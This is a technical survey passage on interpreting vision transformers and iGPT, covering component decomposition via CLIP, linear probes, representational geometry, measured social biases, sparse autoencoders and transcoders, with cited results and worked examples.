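Most ViTs have no text encoder to label their components. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, get around this by translating each component's contribution into CLIP's space. They train one linear map per component so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, since stretching some directions could make a minor feature of a component look like its main one.

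The translation could be checked on DeiT-B/16 because its class matrix provides labels without CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the labels obtained through CLIP exactly matched those from the class matrix, compared with 8% when a single map was used for all components. This measure counts near misses as errors, but the labels still reflect the translation as much as they reflect DeiT, and individual labels are unreliable.

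The roles of components were also less distinct than in CLIP. Many components encoded the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet, so a list of head labels for such a model would contain many near-duplicates. In some larger models, no single component responded strongly to any feature. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore rank all components by their importance for a feature instead of giving each component one label. Replacing the direct contributions of the last few layers with averages reduced the accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 to zero, but in models trained on ImageNet, more than half of the layers had to be replaced to get the same result.

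### Why small direct contributions can mislead

The MLP blocks in CLIP seem to matter very little by this method. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell by 3.18 percentage points in ViT-B/16, 1.13 in ViT-L/14 and 1.65 in ViT-H/14.

The experiment changes only what the MLP blocks add directly to the final class token. All later layers and the patch tokens still receive the original MLP outputs. If an MLP block detects fur in a patch and a later head carries this information to the class token, the decomposition counts it as the head's contribution.

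Gandelsman and colleagues later showed that information does take this route by measuring the second-order effects of CLIP's neurons. In ViT-B/32, the MLP layers with the largest second-order effects come just before attention layers 9 to 11, which make the largest direct contributions.

This also explains how Vilas and colleagues could find strong class information in the MLP blocks of other ViTs. They examined what these blocks write into all tokens, including the patches, while the decomposition of CLIP includes only what reaches the output directly from the class token. A label such as "colours" on a late head thus describes the information the head delivers. MLP neurons several layers earlier, whose keys nobody has interpreted, may have computed the colours.

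## What pixel prediction leaves unreadable in iGPT

Patch decoding relies on a ViT's class matrix, and the decomposition of CLIP relies on a text encoder, but iGPT has neither. Its only output layer turns a token into scores for the 512 colours in its palette, so decoding its internal states through this layer can describe them only in terms of colours.

### Decoding a token into colours

In *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, nostalgebraist decoded GPT-2's states as the model processed part of a research abstract. After the words "model with 175", an intermediate layer's top guess was "million". The correct word was "billion", but a reader can still infer from the guess that the state had something to do with large numbers, because the output vocabulary consists of words.

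When iGPT-L processes a 32 by 32 pixel picture of a husky in the snow, the token at position 500 belongs to the pixel in row 16, column 20. After layer 20, this token consists of 1,536 numbers. To decode it, we normalise these numbers, multiply them by the output matrix and apply a softmax, which gives a probability for each of the 512 possible colours of pixel 501. If pale grey gets 0.5, white 0.3 and dark grey 0.1, the state apparently encodes a prediction of a pale pixel, but the same probabilities would fit fur, snow, a cloud or a concrete wall. A husky with black fur would give quite different probabilities.

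The output matrix also maps the token's 1,536 numbers to only 512 colour scores, so at least 1,024 independent directions in the normalised token have no effect on those scores. If iGPT-L stored "dog" along one of these directions, the decoded colours would be the same with or without it, although later layers could still use it. GPT-2 and ViT-B/16 have less of this problem because their output matrices produce more scores per token than the token has numbers (50,257 scores from 1,600 numbers in GPT-2, and 1,000 from 768 in ViT-B/16).

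Because of the attention mask, token 500 also contains nothing about the lower half of the picture. A decoded map of the whole image would compare tokens that have received very different amounts of information.

We could also decode what an MLP neuron adds to a token into pixel colors, as Vilas and colleagues did with class names. In an example from OpenAI, a model takes a mix of brown and green pixels for a leafy branch and continues the image accordingly. Decoding a neuron involved in this would show the browns and greens, but not that they belong to a branch.

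### What linear probes found

A model that can generate recognisable objects, such as dogs, presumably has some internal representation of them, an idea known as "analysis by synthesis". Chen and colleagues used linear probes to test this in iGPT. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the average of the normalised tokens at the input of the attention block and left iGPT's own weights unchanged. With ten classes, the classifier for iGPT-L has 15,360 weights, compared with 1.4 billion in the model.

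On CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, a probe on the best layer of iGPT-L reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 94% for probes on a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet with labels. With only four labelled pictures per class, the iGPT-L probe reached 73.2%. A classifier can't learn much about what frogs or trucks look like from four pictures of each, so iGPT must already have separated the classes fairly well.

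Probe accuracy in iGPT-L rose steeply, peaked near layer 20 of 48 and then declined slowly, whereas in networks trained to classify it tends to rise through to the final layer. Chen and colleagues suggest that each position first gathers context to build a picture of the whole image, then uses it to predict the next pixel. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the final layer was only 2.4 percentage points below the best layer's. A probe could therefore still sort images into the ten classes with about 94% accuracy from the final tokens, just before the output layer turns them into colours.

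ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, was harder:

| Model | Input in pixels | Numbers given to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 32 × 32 | 512 | 41.9% |
| iGPT-M | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 54.5% |
| iGPT-L | 32 × 32 | 1,536 | 60.3% |
| iGPT-L | 48 × 48 | 1,536 | 65.2% |
| iGPT-XL | 64 × 64 | 3,072 | 68.7% |
| iGPT-XL | 64 × 64 | 15,360 (five layers) | 72.0% |

Accuracy rose with the size of the model and of the picture. The results for iGPT-XL don't isolate either factor, because Chen and colleagues also trained it on 100 million additional images from the web. (The abstract in the conference proceedings instead gives 69.0%, for a version that replaced pixels with the codes of a separate compression network.)

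Even if the probe had scored low, the information could still have been in the model. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of iGPT-L to fill in hidden pixels instead of predicting the next one. Its best ImageNet probe scored 6 points lower, but after they fine-tuned all the weights of both versions, it reached 66.5% and the next-pixel version reached 66.3%.

### Whether iGPT uses this information

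The direction a probe finds depends on the researchers' labels, so iGPT may not use it. Because iGPT has no class matrix, it may not use any class direction at all. Vilas and colleagues found that even in ViT-B/32, high probe scores did not predict which patches mattered to the decision.

Indirect evidence suggests that iGPT uses information about objects to predict pixels. Across training stages and model sizes, models that predicted pixels better also had higher probe accuracy. We would expect this if recognising a dog helps to predict its pixels, but training could also improve the two abilities separately.

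A newer study suggests that how well a model completes images is at least partly separate from how well a probe can identify the class from its tokens. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained next-pixel models of up to 449 million parameters, two of them matched in size to iGPT-S and iGPT-M, to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training images. As computation grows, the amount of data has to grow three to five times faster for the best image completions than for the best probe accuracy. The model that completes images best for a given amount of computation is therefore not the one whose tokens allow the most accurate classification.

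A direct test would remove the information and see what happens. Let u be a direction of length 1 that a probe associates with "dog" at layer 20. Replacing every token t with

t − (t · u)u

deletes whatever the token contains along u. If the later layers use it, the model should now give the true pixels of dog pictures a lower probability, while its predictions for other pictures should change much less.

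*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, sets out conditions for experiments of this type. The ablation must have a larger effect than comparable controls on data not used to choose what to remove, and the performance measure must be able to fall. GPT-2 small scores 0.0% on the study's arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score. For iGPT, random directions could serve as controls, and the log-probability of the true pixels could always fall further. No one appears to have published this experiment.

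### The shape of the middle layers

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) is the most detailed study of iGPT's internal states. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues passed 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through iGPT-S, M and L, averaged each layer's tokens as Chen and colleagues had done, and examined how the resulting points were arranged.

One of their measures is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe where a point lies among the others. They estimated it from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.03 in 22. So the closer the two distances are, the higher the dimension.

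In iGPT-L the dimension first rose to 32, then fell to 22 at about 40% of the network's depth, and later formed a second, lower peak. The low point is near layer 20, where the probes worked best. Valeriani and colleagues also measured the share of each photograph's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class. This share peaked at the same depth, reaching 15% in iGPT-S, 27% in iGPT-M and 35% in iGPT-L, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance. They had trained no classifier, so the grouping must come from iGPT itself. Even at that peak, almost two thirds of the neighbours in iGPT-L belonged to other classes.

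Valeriani and colleagues compare the model to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This fits the two phases that Chen and colleagues proposed. Researchers can also use the low point to decide where to look for class information, without needing any labels. But the low point doesn't show which heads and neurons do the compressing, or what else the 22 dimensions describe. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a thesis that discusses these results, raises the question of whether iGPT is even representative of networks trained without labels.

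### Social biases

When OpenAI released iGPT, it warned that a model that had learned to associate scientists with men might complete pictures of scientists mostly with men. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) looked for such associations in iGPT-L by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair, for example, flowers with pleasant words.

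Their version compares the averaged layer-20 tokens of different images. To test whether iGPT associates men with careers and women with family, they collected 40 images of men (X), 40 of women (Y), 21 related to careers (A) and 21 related to family (B). For each image w in X or Y, they computed

s(w) = mean cosine similarity to A − mean cosine similarity to B

and from these values an effect size:

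d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both

If s averages 0.03 for men and 0.01 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then d is 0.5. A large d therefore means the groups differ consistently, even if the difference in similarity is tiny. The p-value is the share of random regroupings of X and Y that produce a stronger association than the real grouping does.

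Steed and Caliskan repeated the tests on the output layer's colour scores. The table shows six of the 15:

| Groups compared | Associated with | d, layer 20 | p | d, output layer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin and fat people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.67 | < 0.001 | −0.84 | 0.97 |
| Light and dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.26 | < 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Men and women | Career, family | 0.62 | < 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
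| Men and women | Science, liberal arts | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.32 | 0.91 |
| European and African Americans | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.62 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.62 |

At layer 20, eight of the 15 tests were significant, all in the same direction as the biases found in people. Steed and Caliskan counted any p below 0.1 as significant, so one or two tests would be expected to pass by chance. Some groups were also very small. The race test in the last row used six images per group. When they repeated it with 40, they found a strong association of white people with pleasantness (d = 1.16, p < 0.001).

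Only two tests were significant at the output layer, about as many as chance would produce. The pictures iGPT-L generated did show such biases, but someone who examined only the colour scores would have found almost no sign of them. Steed and Caliskan gave the model ten artificial portraits cropped below the neck, five of men and five of women, and had it complete each one eight times. For the women, 52.5% of the completions showed a bikini or a low-cut top. For the men, 42.5% showed a suit or other career-specific clothing, and 7.5% a bare chest or a low-cut top. The difference is large, but ten faces are too few to estimate how often this happens in general.

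Steed and Caliskan attribute the associations to the way photographs on the web portray people, and cite studies of image collections that support this. They did not trace the associations to particular attention heads or MLP neurons. We also don't know whether the associations at layer 20 cause the suits and bikinis in the completions. One way to find out would be to remove the direction that separates men from women at that layer and generate the completions again.

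### Mechanistic work on later image generators

No published study appears to trace a circuit in iGPT, label its MLP neurons or test which of its attention heads matter for a given prediction. Other work on the model has different aims. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021), for instance, trained small networks in the style of iGPT and compared designs with and without built-in assumptions about images.

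iGPT has probably been neglected partly because training it takes so much computation. OpenAI needed the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 graphics processor to train iGPT-L, compared with about 70 for a convolutional method with similar results, and considered iGPT impractical for real applications. Yan and colleagues expect pixel-by-pixel modelling to become feasible within five years, but their study is about scaling and uses probes only to score the models.

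Most later autoregressive image models predict something other than pixels. Next-scale models, also called visual autoregressive (VAR) models, first predict a coarse, compressed version of the whole image and then add finer and finer detail. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, describe the interpretability of such models as "largely underexplored". Their method, LoCo, looks for the places where a concept in a text prompt enters the image. For every layer, scale and position, it computes the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors from the concept's words and measures the length of the result. It then averages this score over many prompts and selects the top 5% of places.

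To test the selection, Jiang and colleagues kept the original prompt but gave the selected places the text of a neutral one, such as "a person" instead of "The Batman". With Infinity-8B and 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, this reduced detected cases of nudity from 211 to 55, which shows that the selected places affect the generated images. But the swap also made ordinary images worse, raising a measure of their difference from real images from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning the model at the selected places raised this measure only to 29.9 but left 75 detected cases of nudity.

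LoCo depends on the prompt, which researchers use to decide what to look for and which words to follow. It can't be applied to iGPT, which receives only pixels and so has no prompt. LoCo also measures what attention brings to a position, but not what the MLP blocks then do with it.

*SparVAR* (2026) found that tokens from the coarse early scales of Infinity, a next-scale model, receive a large share of attention, and used this to speed up the model. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) turned a next-scale model into a classifier that picks the class label under which an image is most probable. This again requires a model that accepts labels as input.

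*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as "still emerging" even for ViTs, and the studies it lists concern ViTs and models that combine images with text. Researchers could do similar work on iGPT, since the weights of three of its four sizes are public and tools for GPT-2 should need little adaptation. But they would have to work out what each component represents from the pictures that activate it, because the model can only output colours.

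## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Labelling a component from the pictures that activate it works only if those pictures have something in common, and for polysemantic neurons they often don't. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides other units to label. It is a small, separate network that learns to express each of the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If neurons have several meanings because of superposition, each dictionary entry should ideally match one feature. An SAE needs neither class names nor a text encoder, so the method would also work on iGPT, but the main vision studies are on CLIP and DINOv2.

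### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, recorded patch tokens after layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/16 while it processed ImageNet photographs. They trained an SAE on 100 million of these tokens. Its encoder turns a token x of 768 numbers into a code f of 24,576 numbers:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

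Because of the ReLU, each number in the code is either zero or the positive strength of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds the token:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a fixed starting vector plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₂₄₅₇₆)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt token. The second, called an L1 penalty, drives most strengths to zero. Stevens and colleagues keep every direction at length 1, since the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. The mathematics doesn't determine λ, so they tried three values and chose between them by looking at the resulting features.

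The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. For example, if a feature on its own has a true strength of 2, the loss is lowest at 2 − λ/2. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty. Instead, it keeps the K largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK, a common variant, applies the limit to a batch as a whole, so a complicated patch can use more than K features and a plain one can use fewer.

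The two matrices of this SAE contain about 38 million weights, nearly half as many as ViT-B/16, and the SAE describes the tokens at only one layer.

### Separating two overlapping features

Suppose a token has only two numbers and the SAE has learned three directions, for "fur", "snow" and "wheel". The fur direction is (1, 0) and the snow direction is (0.6, 0.8), so they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. A patch contains fur at strength 2 and snow at strength 1, so its token is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

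| Feature | Direction | Dot product with the token | Encoder weights | Encoder output | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 2.6 | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 |
| Snow | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.56 | (−0.8, −0.6) | −2.56 | 0 |

Simple dot products overstate both features because each product also picks up part of the other feature. The encoder's weights are separate from the feature directions, so it can correct for this overlap. The decoder then rebuilds the token exactly from the code (2, 1, 0).

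Strengths of 2.35, 1.75 and 1 would also rebuild it exactly, though this code includes a wheel that isn't there. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty favors the first because its strengths add up to 3, compared with 5.1 for the second. A TopK SAE with K = 2 also keeps the right two features, but with K = 1 it would lose the snow.

In practice, the SAE also has to learn the directions, which it can do only if fur and snow occur in varying proportions. If every furry patch contained half as much snow as fur, a single "fur in snow" entry would rebuild all of them, at a strength of 2.72 instead of the combined 3 for separate fur and snow entries.

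### Choosing layers, tokens and labels

Researchers who train an SAE on a ViT have to choose a layer. Many choose a late one, where they expect to find features that represent objects and their parts.

Researchers also have to choose whether to train an SAE on the class token or the patches. An SAE trained on class tokens gives one list of features for the whole image. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 features, on all 197 tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16, again after layer 11. PatchSAE can show that "dog's nose" is active on one patch and "yellow flowers" on another. But as Vilas and colleagues found by patch decoding, a token this deep also contains information from other patches, so the patch where "dog's nose" is active may not be the one that shows the nose.

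To present a feature to a person, Lim and colleagues collect the photographs in which it is most active and brighten the patches according to its strength. They also calculate how its activation is spread over ImageNet's classes:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the first class's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds only to hens has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to two classes has 0.69. Features with low entropy tended to represent a specific class. Those with high entropy included shared visual styles, but also many features that were rarely active and had no recognisable meaning. One feature responded to the printed word "MILK".

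### Testing a feature by changing it

Stevens and colleagues argue that a label is only a hypothesis until someone changes the feature and observes what the model does. They encode a token, record the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, change one strength in the code, decode it, and add e back. For a feature j with direction dⱼ, this amounts to

x′ = x + (new fⱼ − old fⱼ) dⱼ

so everything the SAE failed to rebuild stays in the token. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

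In one test, a linear classifier identified 200 bird species from CLIP's class token with 79.9% accuracy. The researchers selected the wing in a picture of a blue jay, found a feature that responded most strongly to images of blue feathers, and suppressed it. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing "sand" on every patch changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth" and "water" and left the other labels nearly unchanged.

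These are selected examples. Stevens and colleagues do not report how often such interventions succeed, or what happens when they suppress a random feature by the same amount.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) included such controls and found much weaker effects. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to tell 70 families of aircraft apart with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma then trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the network's last stage, picked eight features that looked meaningful, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, and took the 50 patches where each was most active.

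| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the patch | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature from the whole image | 0.10 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature | 0.00 | 0% |

The features point to areas that matter, but the classifier barely depends on any single feature. Blurring a landing gear removes every feature in that area, whereas the SAE intervention removes one and leaves the others to support the same prediction. The study covers only one small network and eight features chosen by hand, so it doesn't refute the bird examples, but it shows why they should be reported with a success rate.

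Removing features in groups has a larger effect. For each ImageNet class, Lim and colleagues switched off the features that were most often active, which lowered CLIP's accuracy sharply. Switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number became large. In another test, they kept only the features most often active for a class and removed the rest, and accuracy rose with the number they kept. This test is weaker evidence, because choosing features by the true class gives the model information about the correct answer.

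Lim and colleagues then compared CLIP with a version adapted to new tasks by MaPLe, a method that adds trained tokens and leaves the original weights unchanged. On a flower dataset, adaptation raised accuracy from 56% to 88%, yet the most active features for each class stayed almost the same. They conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing features to new classes. But their SAE had learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so anything new in the adapted model could have ended up in the reconstruction error.

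### Whether a feature has one meaning

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for how consistently a feature responds to a single concept. They pass many photographs through a second network, usually DINOv2, and measure how similar each pair is. A feature's score is the average similarity over all pairs, with more weight on pairs in which both photographs activate the feature strongly. A feature that responds only to close-ups of koalas scores about 0.9.

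To check the score against human judgement, researchers showed people the top images for each of two features and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they were very different.

They trained SAEs on class tokens from CLIP ViT-L/14, with K = 20. These are the results for the model's final output, which has 768 numbers:

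| Features in the SAE | Best score | Average score | Variation rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

The SAE's features scored far better than the original vector's coordinates even when there were no more features than coordinates, so sparsity helps by itself. The best scores are close to perfect, but the averages are low, and most features are far less focused than the koala feature.

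The comparison with raw coordinates overstates the advantage of SAE features. A raw coordinate has some value for every photograph, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random photographs, whatever its strongest activations have in common. With CLIP as the second network, raw coordinates score 0.48 and SAE features average between 0.54 and 0.62. The comparison also omits the hidden neurons of an MLP block, which Ghiasi and colleagues found much easier to visualise. Some good features would score poorly too, such as a clean detector of vertical edges, which would respond to photographs with nothing else in common.

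Pach and colleagues also tested how the features affect a model's output, by connecting an SAE to the image encoder of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. For each of 1,000 features, they set the feature's strength to 100, gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a one-word description. The similarity between LLaVA's answer and the images that activate the feature most strongly rose from 0.21 to 0.26, on a scale where unrelated images and class names score 0.19 and matching ones 0.28. Raising a feature's strength can therefore push the output towards the feature's apparent meaning, but this doesn't show that LLaVA relies on the features at their normal strengths.

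### Labels that fit only the top images

A label based on a few strongly activating images may not describe the feature in general. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They searched DINOv2's dictionary for a counterpart and found a feature that was active on the same Brazilian pictures. They would have labelled it "Brazil" if they had looked only at those pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

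Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested feature labels by using them to predict activations. They divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a model describe every square in words. A language model read the descriptions for five of a feature's top images, along with the feature's activations, and wrote a label. It then used the label to predict the activations on five other top images and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

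In tests of 27 combinations of SAE type, model (DINOv2, ViT or SigLIP, a relative of CLIP) and dataset, the SAEs rebuilt 89 to 99% of the variation in the tokens, but average label scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that people can describe the features.

Part of the problem may be that the language model works from descriptions, which leave out visual detail. The descriptions do carry some information, because the score fell to about zero when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them. In a small study, 16 people tried the same task for two features, "branches" and "water", and did worse than the language model. Their scores and the model's correlated at 0.62, but with only 14 images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) avoids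 using descriptions by comparing features with concepts that people have annotated in images.

Some of the SAEs in the study were also barely sparse. Those trained with an L1 penalty had about half of their features active at once, so their low scores are weak evidence about SAEs that activate only a few. The sparsest type activated 0.8% of its features and had label scores between 0.28 and 0.43.

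Chiaburu and colleagues also found that Pach and colleagues' score did not correlate with the label score, and concluded that no single measure is enough. The values they reported for Pach and colleagues' score were very low, at most 0.11. One possible reason is that the formula, as printed by Pach and colleagues, divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. A rarely active feature would then score near zero even if all its images were identical. The sparsest SAEs did have the lowest values, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

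The test for labels uses only random images and the images that activate a feature most strongly. A label could therefore score high and still be wrong for the many images that activate the feature moderately.

### What the reconstruction misses

An SAE describes the reconstruction x̂ rather than the original activation x that the model uses. When Lim and colleagues replaced CLIP's tokens with PatchSAE's reconstructions, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. The loss is modest, so the dictionary evidently keeps most of what the classifier needs. But it is unclear which features the reconstruction omits, and losing a rare detail that matters for a few photographs would hardly affect the average error.

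Allowing more active features reduces the error but makes the features less focused. In one of Pach and colleagues' setups, the SAE rebuilt 31.3% of the variation with K = 1 and 74.9% with K = 50, while scores for how well each feature kept to a single meaning fell. Adding the error back, as Stevens and colleagues do, keeps the information the SAE missed in the experiment but doesn't explain it. If part of "blue feathers" is in the error, suppressing the feature leaves that part in place.

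### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

If an SAE discovers the features a model uses, training it again should produce the same ones. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, this average was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

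Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half the features staying the same and half being new. But the average could be the same if every feature had changed somewhat, since similarities of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have the same mean as four similarities of 0.5. Either way, a statement such as "DINOv2 has no feature for Brazil" may be true of one dictionary and false of the next.

Their solution is to build every direction from real activations. They summarise the training tokens as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C, and require the dictionary to be

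D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of the centres. Λ allows small deviations from these averages. This raised stability on DINOv2 to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction (89.3% of the variation, against 89.5% for TopK). When trained on collages of four objects, SAEs using the new method separated the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

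Some of the added stability may have other causes. The new dictionary's directions resemble each other much more than the TopK SAE's do, and similar directions are easier to pair up. In the published pseudocode, W also starts from the same values in every run, so runs that share the same centres would begin with the same dictionary. The collage result is better evidence that the constraint improves the features themselves, because it doesn't depend on pairing dictionaries.

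Another reply is that SAEs may need to be compared by groups of features rather than single ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features differed between SAEs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Two SAEs might therefore represent birds in the same subspace but divide it into different features.

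### Features that split as the dictionary grows

The researcher also chooses the number of features, and a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones. "Dog" might become "husky", "terrier" and "dog's nose". The training objective encourages this. Suppose "dog" and "lying down" have perpendicular directions and both occur at strength 1. Using both entries gives an L1 penalty of 2, whereas a single entry for "dog lying down", pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same token with a penalty of 1.41. In a TopK SAE, the combined entry frees a place for another feature. Only a large dictionary has room for such combined entries.

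Pach and colleagues' results are consistent with this. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 49,152 features, the best score rose to 1.00 while the average fell from 0.23 to 0.13. The larger dictionary had more focused features, but they made up a smaller share of the total. A perfect score is also less impressive in such a large dictionary, because a feature that responds to just two nearly identical photographs would also score 1.00. Reconstruction is little help in choosing a size, since sixteen times as many features reconstructed only four percentage points more of the variation.

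Matryoshka SAEs, which produced these numbers, are meant to limit splitting. Training makes the first few features reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and does the same for successively larger groups, each including the one before. The early features therefore have to be general, while later ones can be specific. Pach and colleagues tested this on photographs of species, using group sizes that matched the levels of the biological classification. The images that most strongly activated a feature in the smallest group had a common ancestor at an average depth of 3.33 in the classification, compared with 4.06 for the features added last. Later features were generally more specific, as intended, but the difference was small, and the second group was the most general.

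Splitting might also explain some of Sharma's results. One landing-gear feature was most active only on Boeing 737s and another only on the Dash 8. If the dictionary holds several features for similar parts, removing one will have little effect.

### What a stable dictionary found in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a stable SAE to describe DINOv2-B with 32,000 features, of which eight are active per token on average. The SAE reconstructed more than 88% of the variation in the model's activations. They then examined which features matter for different tasks. A feature's importance is easy to calculate when a linear classifier w is applied to the tokens. A feature with strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ adds fᵢ(dᵢ · w) to the output, and averaging this contribution over many tokens gives the feature's importance.

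Classification used a broad range of features. Segmentation relied mainly on features for object borders, and depth estimation on three families of depth cues. Some features were active only on the register tokens and represented properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

The most surprising were "Elsewhere" features, which are active all over an image except on the object they help to classify. A person seeing only the highlighted patches would probably label such a feature "background" and miss its connection with the object. Patches outside an object can evidently contain evidence about it. This might be related to the inverted maps that Schaffer and colleagues found for animals in DINOv2.

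Fel and colleagues also question SAEs' assumption that a token is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions. Many of their features had similar directions, and the tokens of a single image formed a smooth, connected set instead of separate groups. They propose that a token combines several mixtures, each with its own landmarks. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. If so, an SAE may split a continuous range of browns into separate features, with the number depending on the dictionary's size.

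They present this as a hypothesis. Some of the evidence could be an artifact of their method, because an SAE that builds its directions from averages of real tokens tends to produce similar directions. But the smoothness of the tokens within an image comes from DINOv2 itself, not the SAE.

### States without the steps between them

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what role it plays in the computation. The blue jay experiment does the first, by showing that CLIP's tokens contain a direction for something like blue feathers and that the species classifier is sensitive to it. It doesn't show how CLIP computed that direction from the pixels, or how layer 12 combined it with the shape of the beak.

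Training more SAEs would not fill this gap. SAEs for layers 5 and 6 might find "thin dark curve" and then "spectacle frame" on the same patches, but something else in the image may cause both features. Even if suppressing the first weakens the second, we still don't know which heads and neurons link them. The SAE's encoder doesn't show this either, because its weights detect a spectacle frame in a token the model has already computed and play no part in producing it. To describe how the MLP block helps produce the feature, a sparse network would have to predict the block's output from its input, as a transcoder does.

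## Replacing MLP blocks with sparse parts and tracing circuits

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but an SAE rebuilds the activation it takes in, whereas a transcoder takes in the token x that enters an MLP block and predicts the vector that the block adds to the residual stream:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec f + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

If the prediction is accurate enough, researchers can take out the MLP block and run the model with the transcoder in its place.

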